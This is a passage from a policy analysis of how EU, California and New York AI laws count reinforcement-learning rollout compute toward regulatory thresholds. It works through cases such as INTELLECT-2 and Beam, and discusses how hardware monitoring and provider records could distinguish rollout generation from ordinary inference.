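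The counting rules don't mention rollouts, but they should cover them, because a rollout is text that a model generates for training. The example closely resembles the case of a trainer that discards groups of rollouts with no training signal. It is less clear whether a developer must count rollouts that arrive late or fail a validator's checks, since those play no part in choosing the useful ones. Running the policy in a compressed format doesn't change the count, because every operation counts equally regardless of precision.

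A network might be able to exclude rollouts from its compute total by publishing them. The Commission's guidelines don't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A network that posted its rollouts online could argue that only the trainer's compute counts. At INTELLECT-2's reported ratio of rollout to training compute, that would remove more than four-fifths of the total. The Commission would have good reason to reject the argument, because a developer can easily identify rollouts that its own network produced.

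A group that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the group can't determine or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A group that does become a provider has to document only the modification. Most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

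Rollouts may not count toward that third when the base model is below the systemic-risk threshold. For such models, the guidelines define training compute as computing that directly contributes to parameter updates. The trainer's work clearly does, but a worker that generates text doesn't update any parameters, so on a literal reading its compute is excluded, even though generating rollouts is the stage strangers can do most easily.

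The two tests also leave a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated group trains it further with 0.25 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, but the original developer never crossed the threshold, and the group added only 28% of the original compute, less than the one-third that would normally make it the provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute.

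### How California and New York count

SB 53's compute threshold counts compute from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total. Reinforcement learning requires rollouts, so the natural reading includes the compute used to generate them. SB 53 doesn't settle whether discarded rollouts count.

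The base model's training can therefore help make the result a "frontier model" without necessarily making the group that modified it a "frontier developer". The definition of a developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. A group that adds 10²⁴ FLOP to a downloaded model trained with 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP creates a frontier model, but the group itself has used only a hundredth of the threshold. A court could still count the group as a frontier developer, because the definition refers back to the cumulative count, but the narrower reading better fits the words "the person has used".

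New York copied these rules when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a provision that would have covered models made by distilling a frontier model, along with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. Cooley warns that later reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold. This is clearly true if one company does all the training, but it is doubtful if someone else did most of it.

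| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Generating rollouts | Counts toward the total, unless the rollouts are public | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Discarded rollouts | Mostly count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Base model's training | Counts for the model, but a modifier must add a third to become a provider | Counts for the model, but probably not for a new developer | Same as California |
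| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Sending weights to rollout workers probably doesn't count as deploying the model in either state, because both laws' definitions of "deploy" exclude access given to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating a model. But large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, and that would be difficult for a developer that sent new weights to hundreds of strangers at every training step.

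The thresholds may change. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ figure separately, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. A bipartisan US draft bill would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

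### How far INTELLECT-2 was from the thresholds

An INTELLECT-2 step has 4,096 rollouts, which come to about 33 million tokens at an assumed average of 8,000 tokens per rollout. Generating them takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at 64 billion FLOP per token.

The next table adds the compute used to train on those tokens, which is three times as much per token as generating them. The last row also assumes that workers generated 13.5 times as many tokens as the trainer used, as the reported FLOP ratio would imply. That ratio is doubtful, so the row is an upper estimate.

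| What counts | FLOP per step | Steps to reach 10²³ | Steps to reach 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁵ at 22 minutes a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts used | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 48,000 | 4.8 million | 200 years |
| Generating them and training on them | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 12,000 | 1.2 million | 50 years |
| The same, plus discarded rollouts | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2,900 | 290,000 | 12 years |

The run lasted at most about 920 steps, so it used between 8 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP. Even the higher figure is less than a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

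Alibaba pretrained the Qwen 2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter base model. INTELLECT-2's training added less than 1% to that, and Prime Intellect would have had to add 33% to become the provider under the guidelines. At the same pace, reaching 33% would have taken about a year and a half by the highest count of the run's compute, or almost eight years counting only the trainer's work. The model also came out three months before the guidelines' duties for providers began.

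### Beam's reinforcement learning in FLOP

Beam's run was far larger, but converting its GPU-hours to FLOP requires an assumption about utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run used. The Commission accepts this method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization.

Lambert's estimate of 7.1 million GPU-hours would come to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the GB300s ran at full BF16 speed. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting 6*N* FLOP per token.

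| Assumed utilization | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Utilization of 40% would be reasonable for some pretraining runs, but it is much too high for generating text one token at a time. If 100 million rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens and the trainer used each once, the total would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5% utilization. Rereading context and generating rollouts that are later discarded would raise utilization, but probably not above 5%.

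Beam therefore probably falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though its reinforcement learning occupied 10,500 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips for four weeks. At BF16 speeds, it couldn't have reached the American threshold even with perfect utilization. A company that assumed the same utilization for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would conclude that Beam exceeds the EU threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, but plausible estimates here differ by more than a factor of ten.

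If another company had done the reinforcement learning on Reflection's pretrained model, the 100 million rollouts would have had to average about 60,000 tokens to add a third of the original compute. That figure includes the compute used to generate the rollouts. If only the trainer's compute counts, the average would have had to be about 79,000. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, so the actual average could be above or below those figures. The company therefore might not have become responsible for the resulting model, even though this was one of the largest disclosed reinforcement learning runs on an open-weight model.

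### Is distributed training a way around the thresholds?

Those who think training-compute thresholds miss this kind of training argue that open-weight models are free, so a group can start from a model it could never afford to train. Reinforcement learning then adds little to the total compute but makes the model much more capable. They add that because the work is spread across many people's machines, no single party does the training that the law regulates.

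People who do this kind of training don't have to train the base model themselves, but a base model powerful enough to be a concern may already have a developer with legal duties. Under the AI Act, those duties apply wherever the developer is based if it offers the model in the EU, and an open-source license doesn't remove them for models with systemic risk. Relying on that developer's duties works for models above the threshold but not for strong models below it, which by these estimates include Beam and probably QwQ-32B. It also requires the developer to anticipate what others will do with the weights. The Commission accepts that a developer can't reasonably foresee the effect of modifications above the one-third line, which implies that it expects developers to foresee the effect of smaller ones.

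The added compute is also small. If 800 volunteers each ran one RTX 5090 around the clock at a tenth of its maximum speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year and take 19 years to reach 10²⁵. Counting compute cumulatively partly solves this problem, because a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. It works less well when different developers train the model in turn. If three unrelated groups each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has used 1.9 times as much as the original, although no group has added a third of the original compute.

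The argument is weakest in assuming that the gain is large, since runs with outside workers have so far added little to the best models available. But DeepSeek made large gains with reinforcement learning that took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. An unrelated company could have done the same to an open base model without counting as the model's provider. A compute threshold would not catch a run like that, even if it taught the model a dangerous skill.

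One party is mostly responsible for the training in systems like INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect ran the trainer, chose the data, distributed the weights and released the model under its own name. Jaghouar and colleagues also describe a ledger that recorded who owned the run and what each worker contributed. In an anonymous project, the ledger might identify only a cryptographic address, but someone would still have to operate a cluster with fast connections.

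The laws can also apply to groups. The Commission's guidelines usually treat a collaboration's coordinator as the provider. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", which could describe a volunteer network. SB 53 has no such definition of its own, but it covers anyone who "initiated the training" with enough computing. An organizer would probably have to count the computing done by paid rollout workers, since paying them amounts to renting their GPUs. Whether donated computing counts is more debatable under a test of what the organizer "has used".

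Experience sharing fits the argument better because a swarm has no central trainer. But each participant trains a separate model, and training one small enough to fit on a home computer takes far less compute than any threshold. Adding up the whole swarm's compute would make little sense because no single model benefits from all of it.

The legal gap comes mostly from open weights and from how little compute reinforcement learning adds to the total, rather than from the use of distributed machines. A company with one rented cluster could download the same base model, run the same reinforcement learning and stay below the same one-third threshold. Distributing the rollouts may make the compute cheaper or easier to obtain.

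### Keep, lower or replace them

The Commission argues for keeping compute thresholds because developers can check whether they will exceed one before they spend money on training, and small companies don't have to commission tests to find out whether they have duties. The Act also lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model isn't among the most advanced.

The main pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026,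 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would spare models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also leave models like Beam, whose developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning that adds few FLOP, further below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold for modified models would address the gap directly. New York's original rule on distillation could cover a distilled model that took far less than 10²⁶ operations. According to Cooley, though, the original law applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so it still exempted small projects. A threshold that covered INTELLECT-2 would have to be at or below about 3 × 10²² FLOP. At the 50% utilization the Commission uses in its examples, an H100 could perform that many operations in about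 18,000 hours, which would cost around $31,000 at $1.70 an hour. Real rollouts would cost more because they use the chip less efficiently, but the threshold would still cover many university projects and small companies. It would also have covered INTELLECT-2 even though that model was barely better than its base.

A lower threshold would make more sense for models derived from a base model that is already dangerous, because a small amount of further training matters more there. The threshold could also use GPU-hours instead of FLOP for reinforcement learning, because FLOP understate how much hardware the run needed. But GPU-hours depend on the type of chip and how efficient the software is, so an inefficient developer would reach the limit sooner.

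Capability tests would avoid the problem of counting training compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation, calls capability evaluations the best measure but accepts that compute could provide legal certainty for now. A test would detect a dangerous skill whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. It could also account for how long a model reasons before answering, which can affect its ability but doesn't add to its training compute.

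Duties triggered by capability tests would begin only after some of the training was done, because a developer needs a model to test. In a volunteer run, every worker already has the weights by then. Someone also has to choose the tests and pay for them. One compromise is to keep the compute threshold for large new models and test modified models against their base, adding further duties only if a dangerous capability has improved substantially. INTELLECT-2 would probably have passed such a test easily. A small project would still need access to tests it could afford, and an anonymous project could ignore them.

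Other proposals regulate the company instead of the model. California and New York partly do this with their $500 million revenue test, and New York's main civil penalties apply only to developers above that threshold. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz describes SB 27, a California bill from December 2026 that would cap the computing power companies devote to AI research and development and require them to spend a minimum amount on safety. Mowshowitz supports the bill as a way to slow AI progress.

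Rules for companies suit a developer like Reflection better than training-compute thresholds do. FutureSearch says Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month renting computing from SpaceX, and spending on that scale is a clearer sign of a major developer than Beam's FLOP count. Spending is also a better measure than revenue, because a new company can spend enormous sums before it earns much. Neither a spending threshold nor a revenue threshold would cover a volunteer network with a small budget, so regulators who rely on rules for companies would have to assume that such networks can't yet build anything dangerous.

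SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Reinforcement learning makes both harder because the total training compute depends on how many rollouts the trainer discards and how efficiently scattered machines generate the rest.

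## Telling rollout generation from ordinary inference

A rule that counts rollouts toward training compute works only if someone can tell when a machine is generating them. That is difficult because a rollout worker and a machine answering users' questions both run the model to generate text, often with the same software. In *Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo*, NVIDIA (2026) promotes its model-serving system as a way to coordinate rollout workers. According to Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a customer with its own trainer gets a normal inference deployment with a few additions.

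### A definition by use

Rollout generation differs from ordinary inference in that its output is used to train the policy that produced it. It still counts as rollout generation if, because of policy lag, the output trains a later version of that policy.

A model might solve the same algebra problem once for a student and once in a training run. The computation and the answers could be identical, but only the second answer is a rollout, because a trainer uses it to update the model. If a developer instead used that answer to train a different model, it would be synthetic data.

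Under this definition, text can become a rollout after the model has written it. If a company stores its users' conversations and trains the same model on them a week later, no measurement of the machine during those conversations could have revealed this. Exact re-running, of the kind Cankaya developed, can confirm which model wrote a text but not what the text was for.

### What workload classifiers detect

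Researchers have become good at detecting training from the outside. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to detect whether each machine was training a model.

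The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, even though almost half of the training runs were disguised as something else. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. In a data center where 100 of 10,000 GPUs were training, one check of each GPU would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Watching for longer would help only a little, since accuracy hardly improved between 15 seconds and two minutes.

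These readings come through software that the GPU's operator controls, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI programs with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in its training data. But the inspector needs physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU.

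Both methods detect the backward pass and the optimizer update, which occur only in training and leave a distinctive pattern in power draw. (Both classifiers did worst on disguised training of small adapters, which updates few weights and so leaves a fainter pattern.) A rollout worker performs neither step, so an accurate classifier should label it as inference. Neither team tested rollout workers, and Rahman and Tajdari didn't test machines serving many users at once, which would be the natural comparison for rollout workers.

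A cruder test, which measures how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it reads from memory, could flag the wrong machine. When Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio, 101 of 286 inference setups fell within the range for training, and prefill matched training almost exactly. A validator checking rollouts would therefore look more like a trainer than the worker that generated them would.

### Signs of a rollout worker

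An observer therefore has to look at what surrounds the computation, and how much of that is visible depends on the observer's position. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines knows who the customer is, how much power the machines draw and how much data they move. A company that hosts the model also handles the prompts and the weights. A network operator sees the size, timing and destination of transfers, but usually not their encrypted contents.

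| Sign | Who could see it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights every few minutes or hours | Model host, chip-level monitor, sometimes network operator | Testing successive versions of a model |
| Many attempts at the same prompt | Model host, inspector with logs | Best-of-many answering, evaluations |
| Token probabilities or inference proofs returned with the text | Model host, inspector with logs | Distillation, audits of paid inference |
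| Steady load day and night | Cloud provider, power meter | Batch services |
| Output sent to a single destination | Cloud provider, network operator | Any app with one central server |
| Calls to a scoring program | Sandbox host, inspector with logs | Evaluations, coding agents that run tests |

The most informative sign of rollout generation is frequent weight updates, because most services run the same model for weeks. But sparse updates make this sign much harder to see on the network. On grail, sending a 7-billion-parameter model in full every six minutes would take an average of 311 Mb/s per worker. Sending a 108 MB patch instead takes 2.4 Mb/s, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Updates to very large models are still conspicuous. Fireworks AI reports an average patch of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model, and each cluster has to download one for every new version.

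A monitor on the chip wouldn't have this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes chips that occasionally record a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weights in their memory. Changing even 1% of the weights changes the hash, so a grail worker's log would show a new hash every few minutes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this logging could be feasible in one to five years. They also list changing weights as a possible sign of training, but are unsure how reliable it would be. This sign would need careful interpretation, since a rollout worker's weights change without any training on that machine.

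Steady load is a weaker sign of rollout generation than it seems, because rollouts vary so much in length. NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning* documentation describes rollout traffic as bursty, with long stretches of prompt shared between rollouts. Ordinary requests to a chatbot also share long stretches of prompt if every conversation starts with the same instructions, so repeated attempts at the same entire prompt are better evidence than a shared opening.

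Tool use doesn't help much either. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, describes how Cursor's rollout system sends tool requests to separate environment servers. Cursor built that system alongside its Cloud Agents, which also work on users' code in remote virtual machines. To tell rollout generation from ordinary inference, an observer would have to know whether a program was computing a reward or running a customer's tests.

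### Hard cases

| Activity | Rollout generation? | Signs that mislead | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk synthetic data for another model | No | False alarm: many attempts, token probabilities, scoring, one destination | The generating model never changes |
| Evaluating a model during training | No | False alarm: nearly all, including new weights | The trainer doesn't use the answers |
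| Best-of-many answering | No | False alarm: many attempts, scoring | A user gets the chosen answer and no trainer uses the rest |
| Batch service | Depends on the customer | False alarm: steady load. Miss: one customer's rollouts blend into the total | Each customer's weights and use of the output |
| Product that learns from live users | Yes | Miss: one attempt per prompt, no scoring program, ordinary daily load | Records of user responses reaching the trainer |

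Bulk data generation can closely resemble a decentralized training run. In Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2, outside workers returned inference proofs, so an observer who used such proofs to identify rollout workers would have wrongly flagged the project as a training run. This mistake might not matter much for counting compute, because the EU's guidelines also count compute used to generate private synthetic data.

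Evaluation is harder to rule out. Developers test successive versions of a model throughout training, often with several attempts per problem and the same scoring programs as training. A machine used for this receives new weights, generates groups of answers and has them scored, as a rollout worker does. The scores are reported instead of being used to update the model, but only someone with access to the trainer's data could confirm that. Even then, the developer could later decide to train on the answers.

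In best-of-many answering, a model writes several answers to a user's question and a program picks the best one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes repeated sampling as one way developers now get more capability from a model after training, sometimes with as much computing as a small training run. Many attempts per prompt are therefore becoming a normal part of inference, and treating them as a sign of rollout generation will produce more false alarms as the practice spreads.

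Batch services process requests that can wait, such as classifying a million documents overnight. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that live inference has to stay near its users, while batch work can move to another time or place. A distant data center with a constant load and no live users could therefore be running an ordinary batch service. The provider's total load doesn't show whether one of its customers is training a model. The provider would have to look at each customer separately, and a customer that regularly replaces its model with a slightly different one would stand out.

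Products that learn from live users cause the opposite problem, since they show almost none of the signs of rollout generation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real conversations. The company updates the weights, tests the new version and can release it as little as five hours after the cycle began. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

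In Cursor's system, the machine serving the customer is also the rollout worker. It needs only one answer per prompt, and the customer replaces the scoring program. It receives new weights every five hours, which would be unusually often for a chatbot but is about 50 times less often than on grail. The definition by use classifies this as rollout generation. That is correct but awkward for a compute threshold, because Cursor would have done the same inference for its customers even without training on the results.

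These cases suggest that an observer should look for the whole loop, in which a machine sends text to a trainer and gets new weights back. Any one sign has an innocent explanation. Repeated exchanges of text and weights between the same two systems are much stronger evidence, though a developer's evaluation machines can show that pattern too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable for regulation, and live learning shows why.

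### Why the trainer is easier to find

The trainer does the backward passes and optimizer updates that workload classifiers recognize. It also needs fast links between its GPUs and several times as much memory as a worker. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, partly because communication between the GPUs reveals it. They tested only single machines with up to eight GPUs, but larger trainers communicate more.

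An inspector who finds the trainer can also estimate how much compute workers elsewhere used to generate rollouts. The trainer's records should show how many rollouts arrived and how long they were, and the inspector can multiply the total number of tokens by 2*N* FLOP. The estimate would leave out rollouts that workers or validators discarded before they reached the trainer.

How much this helps depends on the trainer's size. Beam's trainer had 1,920 GPUs at its peak, which would be hard to overlook. INTELLECT-2's trainer needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP per 22-minute step, assuming 33 million tokens at 10*N* FLOP each. About 20 H100s, which would fit in three servers, could complete a step in that time at 40% of their maximum speed.

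Most verification proposals are designed for much larger projects. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest recognizing frontier training partly by the number of chips and their steady, near-maximum output. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for months. A run with 20 chips for training and hundreds of scattered workers is outside that scope, although they say verifiers should look for large, decentralized collections of chips.

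Some proposals for international agreements would restrict the connections between chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reason that chips joined only by slow cables can run inference but can't train. Slow cables would hinder a trainer spread over many servers, but they would still allow rollout generation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication might therefore do little to slow reinforcement learning. Enforcers of an agreement would still have to find the trainers, including small ones.

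In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya does not think it is enough to know what share of a data center's computing goes to training. The proposed system would keep a verifiable record of every forward pass so that inspectors could later examine a random sample. The sample could show that a machine kept running new versions of a model. Cankaya leaves open how much undeclared inference or reinforcement learning an agreement could tolerate.

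Even a large trainer is a problem if it is abroad, because the workers' country can see only the inference on its own territory. The workers may never contact the trainer directly if they get weights from relay servers, as in INTELLECT-2, or from cloud storage, as with Composer 2. An investigator could trace who pays for the relays or storage, but would probably need the other country's help to inspect the trainer. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed and decentralized training to make runs harder to detect, though they think export controls on chips will remain useful. Those controls are better at preventing a cluster of Beam's size than one with 20 GPUs.

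Networks open to strangers are easier to investigate because they have to advertise for workers. Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-2 publicly, so regulators didn't need a classifier to discover it. An inspector could also join such a network as a worker and see the model, the prompts and how often the weights changed. An inspector couldn't join a private group of companies that used its own clusters in this way.

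For private runs, the company that hosts the workers is often best placed to recognize rollout generation. Fireworks AI sells a service for generating rollouts, described in *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale*, so it knows what customers of that service are doing. Know-your-customer rules would require computing providers to identify their customers and keep records about them. Ansari notes that proposals for such rules usually concern large, identifiable customers with long training jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs. Applying the rules to customers who rent a whole deployment and repeatedly replace its weights would cover many rollout fleets without requiring the provider to examine every chatbot user. It would not cover volunteers who run the model on their own computers.
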